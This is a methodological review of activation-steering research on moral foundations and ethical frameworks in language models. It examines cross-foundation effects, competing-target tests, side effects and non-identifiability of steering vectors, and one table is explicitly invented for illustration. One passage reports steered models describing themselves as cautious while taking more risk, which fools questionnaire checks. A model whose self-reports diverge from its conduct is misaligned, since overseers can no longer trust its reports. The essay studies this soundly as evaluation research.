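On the political question, only four models moved in the expected liberal direction, while six moved in the conservative direction and four didn't move. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because a single question is noisy and instruction tuning teaches models not to describe their own politics. The tuning could explain the four models that didn't move, which are all instruction-tuned. But four of the six that moved in the conservative direction are base models, which haven't had that training. The result doesn't support the paper's claim that steering recovers the known link between binding foundations and conservatism.

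To see whether steering damaged the models, the researchers gave 11 of them 2,000 questions from MMLU. Within the main range of steering strengths, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine lost less than one. At twice the strength, one lost 5.2 points. These results are reassuring for ten of the models. The eleventh, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, scored only 26.45% before steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Its base version scored 76.25% in a related test. The method of reading answers from probabilities probably failed for the tuned version, and the same method produced its MFQ-2 scores. Both failures among the 70 combinations also came from this model.

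All of these tests measure the probabilities that the steered models assign to answer options. The models never had to write a reply or carry out a task. Yu and colleagues list changes in refusals, bias and toxicity among the side effects they did not measure.

### The other four subscales

The largest gap is that Yu and colleagues report each vector's effect only on the matching foundation, although the MFQ-2 has items for every foundation. In their Reddit data, posts about loyalty and posts about authority were hard to tell apart in all 14 models, even along a vector built to separate them (separation of 0.06 to 0.27), so a loyalty vector may well change authority scores too.

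An effect matrix, laid out like the transfer matrix for Schwartz values, would answer this. All the numbers in this one are invented.

| Vector | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Own score minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | **0.30** | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Fairness | 0.22 | **0.21** | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.10 | **0.20** | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
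| Authority | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | **0.18** | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Sanctity | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.25** | 0.20 |

The full matrix reverses the ranking given by the bold figures alone, which would lead a paper to report five successful vectors, with care the strongest. Only the sanctity vector mostly changes the score it is named after. The care vector raises care by 0.30, but it also raises the other four scores by an average of 0.27, so only 0.03 of its effect is specific to care. The loyalty vector raises authority more than it raises loyalty.

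Even the 0.03 might be due to the choice of items. If the changes on the six care items have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of their average is 0.10/√6, or about 0.04, so six different care items could easily have given zero.

The matrix also can't show what the 0.27 shared by all the scores represents. It could be a greater readiness to agree or a stronger concern with all kinds of morality. A developer would mind the first much more, and needs other tests to tell them apart.

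### A loyalty vector in Norwegian

Andersen and Dichas published several rows of a real effect matrix. They gave the original MFQ in Norwegian to six models and compared the results with the answers of 1,282 Norwegians. They also tried to bring the models closer to those respondents, using either a persona in the prompt or a steering vector.

They first checked whether the models' answers depended on what the questions said. The MFQ has two attention items, one that should get a low rating and one that should get a high rating, and 92.2% of the Norwegians passed. Three of the models passed at least as often. The other three failed, yet their foundation scores were close to the human averages, because they gave nearly every item a similar rating in the upper middle of the scale, where the human averages also fall. Qwen3-8B, one of the three that passed, did so 99% of the time with the usual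 scale but only 30% of the time with the scale reversed.

The persona described an adult Norwegian on a survey panel, living in a Nordic welfare state, with a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. It didn't mention any of the foundations. The researchers measured the squared distance between a model's five scores and the Norwegian averages, giving less weight to differences common among Norwegians. The persona reduced this distance by 44% in Gemma 4, 62% in Qwen3-14B and 77% in Qwen3-8B.

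The vectors did much worse. Each came from a single pair of sentences, such as one declaring deep loyalty to family, group and country and one admitting to betraying them without hesitation. The table shows the results for Gemma 4. Without steering, it scored 34.7 for care and fairness and between 22 and 25 for the rest, on a scale from 6 to 36.

| Vector | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from Norwegians (5.42 unsteered) |
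|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, added | −7.7 | −7.8 | +5.7 | +8.4 | +5.9 | 5.67 |
| Loyalty, subtracted | −4.8 | −5.0 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +1.6 | 1.87 |
| Individualizing, added | −6.1 | −1.8 | +6.5 | +8.4 | +6.9 | 8.34 |
| Binding, added | −17.6 | −11.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 8.65 |

Andersen and Dichas's loyalty vector raised loyalty by 5.7 points, more than a standard deviation among the Norwegians, but it raised authority and purity even more. If they had scored only loyalty, the vector would have looked like a success. The individualizing vector, built from a sentence about protecting the vulnerable and treating everyone fairly, raised loyalty by 6.5 points and lowered care. The binding vector lowered all three binding scores.

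Subtracting the loyalty vector, which should push the model towards betrayal, cut the distance between its scores and the Norwegians' by 65%. The model's care and fairness scores started near the top of the scale, so almost anything that made its answers less extreme would have brought them closer to the human average. The smaller distance presumably doesn't mean that the model's moral views became more Norwegian.

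The same caution applies to the persona, since a prompt that asks for a "moderate" outlook could work partly by making answers less extreme. But that can't fully explain its effect, because the persona also raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from about 30% to about 98%, which requires the model to read the labels. The persona seems to have changed how this model took the test as well as what it answered.

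The comparison between prompts and vectors isn't fair. A single pair of sentences makes a poor vector, and two of the three pairs set a sentence against its own negation, so those vectors also include the effect of the word "not". The researchers used layer 15 in every model and chose the steering strength on a model that had failed the attention check.

Prompts still did better in a much broader comparison by Yang and colleagues, who tested 23 methods on up to 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They measured how clearly each concept came through in the model's writing and how much its fluency, knowledge, safety and other abilities suffered. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a written prompt without doing more damage overall. The concepts were not moral ones, but a developer who wants a kinder assistant should at least check whether a prompt works better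 than steering.

### Policy answers and party rankings

A readout can also be too coarse to register a change. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested models steered with emotion vectors on the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire of 38 policy statements run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The Wahl-O-Mat matches voters to parties by how far their answers overlap with the parties' published positions (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026).

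Two of the three models were of little use because their answers stayed fixed on 89% and 95% of the statements. In the third, Mistral-7B, vectors for positive emotions pushed individual answers to the left and vectors for negative emotions to the right, but the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

Both findings can be true because a ranking discards most of the information. Suppose a model agrees with one party on 27 statements and with the second-ranked party on 22. Steering then moves two of its answers from the first party's position to the second's, so the totals become 25 and 24. The lead has shrunk from five to one, but the order is the same, so a researcher who looked only at the ranking would report no effect.

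The emotional result also matters for moral vectors, because a care vector built from descriptions of cruelty may include negative emotion, which in this model would push policy answers to the right. If Moral Foundations Theory is correct, concern for care should go with more liberal answers. The two effects could partly cancel, which would hide both in the political score.

Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector for deontological versus consequentialist reasoning. In Mistral-7B, answers on a test of moral reasoning closely followed the strength of steering in the predicted direction (correlation −0.97). The vector had no comparable effect on either of two political questionnaires, and in Gemma 2 it failed even on the moral test. So a vector that changes answers smoothly on its intended test may not affect other tests. But it isn't obvious that the political answers should have changed,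 since someone who reasons from consequences could favor or oppose a speed limit. A null result counts against a vector only where a theory predicted a change, as it did for Yu and colleagues' political question.

### What to measure for a care vector

A sound test of a care vector needs at least seven kinds of evidence.

| Readout | Example | Result that would count against the name "care" |
|---|---|---|
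| Other foundations | Every subscale of the MFQ-2 | Loyalty and purity rise about as much as care |
| Reversed items | "I rarely think about people who are suffering" | Agreement rises here too |
| Non-moral ratings | "I enjoy long train journeys" | Ratings rise as much as they do on care items |
| Free text | Advice for a user who mentions a sick parent | Replies get longer or gloomier but no more attentive |
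| Conduct | Tasks where the model can help or ignore someone | Choices stay the same |
| Capability | Knowledge questions and following instructions | Care rises only at strengths that damage the model |
| Random vectors | Vectors of equal length, put through the same search for a layer | They raise care about as much |

The first three take almost no extra work, since they only add questions to the same test. Free text takes more work but can reveal changes that nobody thought to ask about. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviors each, such as conciseness or taking the initiative. Another model then scored the replies from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 for each vector, and the typical one changed the score by 0.20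 to 0.25 points.

Most of this variation was in how elaborate or terse the replies were. If a care vector makes replies more elaborate, they could seem more caring just because a long reply has more room for sympathy. Raters should therefore compare replies of similar length.

The angle between two steering vectors was a poor guide to their side effects. Side effects often depended on which of the two vectors was applied, and the angle can't show this because it is the same either way. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues found a closer match between geometry and side effects for Schwartz values, but a developer would still need to steer the model with a vector and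 measure the results to know its effects.

A steered model's behavior matters most to the developer, and there is direct evidence that a questionnaire can't substitute for measuring it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models to take more or less risk. They measured the models' self-reports on two questionnaires and their choices in two games. In one game, the player keeps turning over cards to win points at the risk of a loss, and in the other, keeps pumping up a balloon that may burst. The researchers counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

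| Source of the vector | Changed self-report | Changed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people's traits | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 |

Vectors built from descriptions of bold or cautious people changed how the models described themselves but had no detectable effect on their choices in the games, even at higher strengths. Vectors built from instructions seemed to change both self-descriptions and choices, but they kept only 32% of their effect on choices after the researchers removed directions for superficial cues, mainly words about quantities. Vectors built from choices worked very well in the game they came from but kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

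Kocielnik and colleagues also combined two vectors to make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A developer who checked such a model with a questionnaire would misjudge its conduct.

Risk-taking isn't a moral foundation, and the games measured the probabilities of single choices, not behavior over a long task. Yu and colleagues built their vectors from accounts of other people's misconduct, not from descriptions of a caring person, so those vectors might have different effects. Even so, after this result, a rise on the MFQ-2 is no reason to expect kinder conduct. The 7% figure is also a reason to test more than one task. A vector that made an assistant gentler with a grieving user might not change how it treats a user being cheated by a landlord.

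Capability tests should cover a range of steering strengths as well as a range of subjects. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), stronger steering with vectors for moral judgment lowered accuracy on general tests by one to three percentage points. On the ETHICS benchmark, a vector for relationships left accuracy almost unchanged, while vectors for consequences and emotion reduced it at higher strengths. Testing at only one strength would not have shown that difference. Reporting how much the care score rises for each point of accuracy lost is also useful, because two vectors with the same effect on care may reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

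Comparison with random vectors is the minimum control, and it is often easy to pass. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, random vectors moved the behavior scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the typical side effect. Almost any meaningful vector would beat that, including one for a different behavior. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three vectors of the same size, built for comparison, had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. The right vector did beat the comparison vectors in a Llama model, where it scored 0.82 and none of them exceeded 0.09. As *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out, comparison with a random vector can't remove effects that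 come from asking for any ethical outlook at all, whereas comparison with a vector built for a rival outlook can.

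## Comparing a steering vector with its closest rival

Most steering experiments don't compare a vector with its closest rival, so they can show that steering has an effect, but not that the effect depends on the particular concept the vector is meant to represent. Similarly, a trial that compares Ethiopian coffee with water can show that the coffee keeps people awake, but not that it matters where the beans came from. To test that, the trial would also have to give some participants coffee from another country, such as Kenya.

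If a steered model differs from the unsteered one, the vector changed something. If it also differs from a model steered with a random vector of the same length, the change didn't come merely from disturbing the activations. Neither comparison shows that the effect depends on the concept the vector is named after.

Suppose a researcher builds a "Kantian" vector by recording activations under an instruction to reason like a Kantian and subtracting those recorded under a neutral instruction. The two instructions differ both in the use of an ethical theory and in the choice of Kant's. If the Kantian vector raises a score for Kantian reasoning by 0.20 and a utilitarian vector built the same way raises it by 0.18, only 0.02 of the effect comes from the choice of Kant. A researcher who compared the Kantian vector only with a random vector, which raised the score by 0.01, would probably report a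 success.

### The competing-target test

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, by Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun, turns this comparison into a formal test. The two targets are Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much welfare it produces. The two theories often recommend the same act for different reasons. A Kantian refuses to deceive a friend because deception treats the friend merely as a means, while a utilitarian refuses because the lie would reduce overall welfare. The test therefore scores the reasons in an answer and ignores the verdict.

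1. **Build matched vectors.** The researchers gave each model 64 dilemmas from *MoReBench* and MoralChoice, once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once with a request to apply a framework, including its definition. They recorded the last token's activations at layer 20 and averaged the differences, which gave one vector per framework. Two other recipes for turning the differences into a vector gave almost the same directions.
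2. **Score every answer for both frameworks.** Each model then answered eight new dilemmas with each vector added. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave every answer 0 to 2 points for using a framework's standard, 0 to 2 for applying it to the case, and 0 to 2 for using it to support the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. Merely naming the theory earns nothing.
3. **Compare the two vectors on the same score.** Specificity for Kant is the Kantian score under the Kantian vector minus the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector. The researchers calculated the same difference for utilitarianism and averaged the two.
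4. **Check that the frameworks can be separated.** Asking for a framework in the prompt should raise its score and lower the other one. If it didn't, the scoring would be at fault and the test would reveal nothing about the vectors.
5. **Decide whether the difference is too small to matter.** The researchers set the threshold in advance at 1/12, or about 0.083, which is half of one rubric point.

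Step 3 averages the two specificities so that a vector doesn't look specific just because it is stronger. In the invented effect matrix in the previous section, the care vector raised the care score by 0.30 and the loyalty vector raised it by 0.12, so the specificity for care is 0.18. But the care vector also raised the loyalty score by 0.27, more than the loyalty vector's 0.20, so the specificity for loyalty is −0.07. The average is 0.055, so most of the 0.18 for care came from the care vector's greater strength.

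Step 5 is necessary because an ordinary significance test can't show that two vectors do the same thing. It can miss a real difference if the experiment is small or noisy. Xu and Sun instead calculated a 95% upper confidence bound on the specificity, and called the specificity negligible only if that bound was below 1/12.

### What happened in three models

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
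|---|---|---|---|
| Separation when the prompt names the framework | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Separation when the prompt also defines it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound for any type of vector | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Identical answers from the two vectors, lower strength | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Identical answers from the two vectors, higher strength | 5% | 8% | 31% |

Prompting separated the frameworks' scores by about 0.75 to 1 point on a scale that spans one point. The steering vectors moved both scores alike, and no recipe at either strength came close to the 1/12 threshold. Xu and Sun repeated the test with 24 more dilemmas at the higher strength. Across all 32 dilemmas, the average specificity was 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and 0.00 in Qwen.

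In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy because it is fair and because falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. This answer scored 0.83 for both Kantianism and utilitarianism. Adding either vector left the answer nearly the same and the scores unchanged. When the prompt asked for Kantian reasoning, the model wrote about universal laws and respect for persons, and the scores became 1.00 for Kantianism and 0.00 for utilitarianism. Most of this separation came from dropping the utilitarian reasons, since the Kantian score rose by only 0.17.

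Any consistent grader must give identical answers the same score, so the evidence from identical pairs doesn't depend on which grader is used. These pairs cannot establish the result by themselves, because 95% of the pairs in Llama differed at the higher strength, and comparing those does depend on the grader. A second grader, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same classification of every vector it checked, but its Kantian scores correlated only 0.22 to 0.34 with the first grader's. No people graded the answers. Both graders can detect the large effect of prompting, but it is less certain how well they would detect a small Kantian shift.

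The vectors in this experiment were also weak. Even the higher strength was only a sixth to a half of the natural norm, the researchers' term for the average difference between the activations under the two instructions. In Qwen, most of the answers that were identical under the two vectors also matched the unsteered answer. Vectors too weak to change the answers will always look interchangeable, so the later experiments with stronger vectors matter more.

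### Stronger vectors, and a comparison with tone

Xu and Sun repeated the test at the natural norm and at twice that norm. They also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone and ran a corresponding test on them with a rubric for tone. The table gives the average specificity of each pair.

| Pair | Strength | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian and utilitarian | Natural norm | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
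| Kantian and utilitarian | Twice the norm | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic | Natural norm | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic | Twice the norm | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Each tone vector moved answers towards its own tone, and at twice the norm the vectors passed the threshold in all three models. So a vector added at a single layer can pass this kind of test.

The framework vectors did worse than the tone vectors in every comparison, but at twice the norm they were no longer clearly interchangeable. In Llama and Qwen, the range of plausible values extended above 1/12. In OLMo, the pair passed the threshold, but only because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it more. At least one of the two also damaged the answers' coherence or accuracy beyond the researchers' limits. The results therefore best support the word "interchangeable"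 in the paper's title at modest strengths.

### Splitting two vectors into a shared and a specific part

The geometry of the vectors suggests why they behave so similarly. Call the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U, and define

s = (v_K + v_U)/2  and  d = (v_K − v_U)/2

Adding and subtracting these gives

v_K = s + d  and  v_U = s − d

So s is what the two vectors share, and d is what distinguishes them. Suppose both vectors have length r and the cosine of the angle between them is c. Then

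|d|² = (r² + r² − 2r²c)/4 = r²(1 − c)/2

|s|² = (r² + r² + 2r²c)/4 = r²(1 + c)/2

For vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.875, the specific part d has a length of 0.25 and accounts for 6.25% of the steering vector's squared length. The shared part s has a length of about 0.97 and accounts for the other 93.75%. The two lengths add up to more than 1 because s and d are perpendicular, which means that their squared lengths sum to 1.

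In two dimensions, the vectors would be (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25). Adding either one moves the model almost entirely along the first axis, and the choice of framework changes only the direction of the small step along the second. If scores change in proportion to step size, each pair's specificity is a quarter of what a full-length step along d would produce.

The framework vectors had cosines between 0.85 and 0.90 in the three models, so 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length was specific to its framework. The tone vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5. This difference fits the idea that a large shared part makes vectors interchangeable, but tone and ethical theory also differ in other ways, since a model can sound optimistic by changing a few adjectives but has to make an argument to reason as a Kantian.

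The result also may not apply to the moral foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's foundation directions had an average cosine of 0.26, so the specific part would have 61% of a direction's length, or 37% of its squared length. The shared part is probably larger in vectors that compare every foundation with the same control texts.

### What the shared part appears to be

To identify the shared part, Xu and Sun recorded the models' activations under several other instructions. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the effect of asking for an ethical framework without naming one. It was less similar to the effect of adding a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the framework definitions, so the length of the instruction doesn't fully explain it. Instructions to apply three other ethical theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics, also produced it. Xu and Sun conclude that the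 shared part represents a request to apply some framework.

The researchers also asked the models to take an economic or a legal perspective. The part shared by those two instructions had a cosine of about 0.7 with the ethical one, compared with only 0.2 to 0.4 for the two tones. The shared part might therefore be better described as "reason from a named point of view" than as anything moral.

Adding the shared part alone made answers more Kantian, with between a seventh and a third of the effect of prompting. A random vector of the same length had about a tenth of the effect of prompting, and the shared part was clearly stronger than the random vector only in OLMo. The utilitarian vector also contains the shared part, so a developer who adds that vector may get slightly more Kantian answers.

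### How much of prompting's effect an edit can recover

One remedy is to remove the shared part and steer along d alone. At its natural norm, d recovered about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector as long as the full framework vectors. At up to four times that norm, it recovered between a quarter and four tenths without unacceptable damage to the answers, while random vectors of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the norm, Llama and Qwen reached just under half, but their answers were too damaged, and OLMo's answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

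The steering vector may fall short because it is averaged over many dilemmas and fits none of them well. Xu and Sun tested this by giving each dilemma its own vector, the difference between the model's activations with and without the framework instruction for that dilemma. These vectors did no better. Steering at other layers didn't help much either, although one pair in Llama reached 0.09 at layer 26.

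They then replaced the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from the prompt that defined the framework. This gave the model exactly the next-token probabilities that prompt would have produced, but the answers that followed barely separated the frameworks, with a specificity between −0.02 and 0.02.

This is probably because a language model can attend to every earlier token as it writes. A prompted model can therefore use the instruction throughout its answer, while the edit only gives the model the right starting point. A developer who wants a model to reason within a particular theory would do better to say so in the prompt.

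### Distinct directions with similar effects

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (2026) studied six moral systems in 13 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but one system's direction could replace another's in steering, though how well depended on the target. All the directions lay in a small shared subspace, meaning that each was a combination of the same few underlying directions. The study links this subspace to endorsement and found it already present in base models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, reshaped the subspace more than later preference training did.

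As in the competing-target test, vectors with different names can have much the same effect. One account describes what they share as endorsement, meaning how far the model approves of something, and the other describes it as a request for a certain kind of answer. A vector for endorsement should change verdicts even when the model gives no reasons, while a vector for a request should mainly change the reasons. The shared part could also differ between the two studies, since it depends on the texts used to build the vectors.

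In earlier work with different colleagues, Weilun Xu found that models represent ethical frameworks partly separately. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe on each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark and tested it on the others. Probes for deontology partly worked on virtue, while probes for commonsense did little better than chance on justice. If models had only one "good or bad" direction, the probes should have transferred more evenly. But the five parts also contain different kinds of questions, and follow-up checks showed that the probes relied partly on the benchmark's templates.

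### Steering between frameworks

Three steering studies challenge the competing-target result more directly, because each reports moving a model between ethical outlooks. They differ from the work behind that result in what their vectors contrast and in their criteria for success.

| Study | Contrast behind the edit | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Sun | A framework instruction and a neutral one | Both frameworks, in every answer |
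| Shi | Questions about a rule and questions about consequences | "Acceptable" against "unacceptable" |
| Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci | One framework and the other | Which framework the answer names |
| Tlaie | A prompt for one school and a prompt for its rival | One of eight schools per answer |

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models whether acts were acceptable. Some questions cited a social rule, and others asked about the effects on the people involved. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction tracked the type of question (correlation 0.90) and was almost unrelated to whether the correct answer was "acceptable" (0.03). A different direction tracked the correct answer and was almost unrelated to the type of question. Shi describes this as sensitivity to how a question is framed and does not claim that the model has adopted a moral theory.

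Even the claim about framing depends partly on the wording of the templates. On 32 newly written questions, a probe identified the framing correctly in 19 (59%), compared with 16 expected from guessing. A simple keyword check got 24 right.

A general push towards approval explains the steering results at least as well as a change of reasoning does. Adding the rule-and-consequence direction made "acceptable" more likely for all four combinations of framing and correct answer. For questions where "acceptable" was correct, the average shift at full strength would raise a 10% chance of that answer to about 51%. Shi argues against a general push because, on ten scenarios where the framings called for opposite answers, steering corrected three rule-framed answers and changed none of the consequence-framed ones. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. A general push could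 also produce it, because it would change only answers that were already close to switching. The models gave no reasons for their answers, so the experiment cannot show whether their reasoning changed.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much finer control in *Where Paths Split*. They blocked some of the pathways associated with one framework and used the resulting activations to find a pair of directions, with a method that suppresses what the frameworks share. A user can then request a mixture of frameworks. For a request of 70% utilitarianism, Llama 2's probability of naming that framework averaged 72%.

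The scoring method may exaggerate how much this result differs from the competing-target result. The model's answer began "From a", and the researchers compared the probabilities that the next word would be "utilitarian" or "deontological". These two shares always add up to one, so they cannot show both kinds of reasoning becoming stronger. In a separate check, people judged that 81% to 85% of the justifications matched the framework named, so the effect went beyond a label. But the edit may only have to control that one word, because once the model has written "utilitarian", the word is part of the text it reads as it continues and can act much like an instruction in a prompt.

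*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) is an earlier attempt at steering. It rescaled the activations of a small model, Gemma-2B, to resemble those for the prompt "Only moral duties matter" and differ from those for "Only consequences matter", or the reverse. It tested this on one dilemma, about whether to report a parent who has committed a crime. The model still chose to report the parent, but the reasons it gave shifted in the intended direction.

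In Tlaie's study, two other language models assigned each answer to one of eight ethical schools. This label can change even if steering increases both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. Suppose an answer scores 0.40 for Kantian reasoning and 0.45 for utilitarian reasoning, so it is labeled "utilitarian". After steering, the scores are 0.70 and 0.65, so the label becomes "Kantian". The labels suggest that the model switched from utilitarian to Kantian reasoning, but it has mostly begun to moralize more.

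The three studies also contrast one outlook with its rival, which should cancel much of what the two share. Xu and Sun tested such a contrast, which recovered only part of prompting's effect. They also cite work by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan in which directions built from such contrasts could still replace one another. But Xu and Sun did not test Yuan and colleagues' edits, which act at several layers and adjust to the model's current activations at every step. The most useful next experiment would be to score those edits for both frameworks, with the words "utilitarian" and "deontological" removed from the answers.

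### Why behavior cannot pick out a single vector

Passing a competing-target test would not prove that a vector is *the* Kantian direction. In an earlier toy example, a questionnaire score was the sum of two activations, harm and unpleasantness. Adding (4, 3) raises that score by 7, and so does adding (7, 0), which changes only harm, or (0, 7), which changes only unpleasantness. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which vector the researcher used.

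Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. For weak steering, the change in a model's output is approximately proportional to the vector:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o is the list of scores the model gives to every possible next token, and J is a table of how much each score changes when each activation changes slightly. Suppose there is a direction n that the output ignores, so that Jn = 0. Then

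J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

The vectors v and v + n point in different directions but have the same effect on the output. Adding any other multiple of n to v also gives the same effect, so infinitely many vectors share it, and behavioral tests cannot distinguish them.

The paper lists three assumptions: the model responds smoothly enough for the approximation to hold, the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and steering has some effect on the output. The argument depends most on a fourth condition, that some direction has no effect on the output. A model with 4,096 activations per token and tens of thousands of possible next tokens could respond at least slightly to every direction. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another.

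Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that large models have many directions that do not affect the output, because activations in the two models they measured vary mainly along 57 to 139 dimensions. As they acknowledge, this does not show that the remaining directions have no effect on the output. They also used only 200 prompts, which limits the variation they could measure to at most 200 dimensions, regardless of the model.

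Their experiments support a weaker claim. Adding random perpendicular directions to the vectors for traits such as politeness and formality changed the measured trait by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But it changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original vector had. The added directions therefore affected the model's output in ways that the trait tests mostly did not detect.

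The paper also reports that adding a perpendicular direction disturbed those scores 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the original vector with a random one. Geometry explains much of this difference. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so replacing one with the other is a larger change than adding a vector of length 1. If the model responded equally to every direction, the expected ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, so geometry may not fully explain them.

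A workshop version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, adds that researchers could recover a unique direction under further assumptions, such as that only a few underlying factors are involved and that the direction stays consistent across layers. Researchers would have to defend those assumptions separately, because the steering results alone can't confirm them.

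### What to call a vector

Non-identifiability matters most for claims about where a model represents something. A researcher can test whether a vector makes the model's answers more caring, because that is a claim about behavior. Claiming that the vector is the model's concept of care also requires evidence that no equally effective vector would be a better candidate.

Some names can still be better than others. In the toy example, a second test that responds only to harm would separate (7, 0) from (0, 7). The competing-target test likewise adds a score whose expected value depends on whether the proposed name or its closest rival is correct. It can rule out a misleading name without identifying a unique direction.

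For a care vector, the closest rival might be a loyalty vector built from texts of the same kind and added at the same layer and strength. Yu and colleagues already have both vectors and a questionnaire that covers both foundations, so they could make this comparison without collecting new texts. If both vectors raised the care score by about the same amount, "moral violations minus odd acts" would be a more accurate name than "care", because it describes only how the researchers made the vector, not what it does inside the model.
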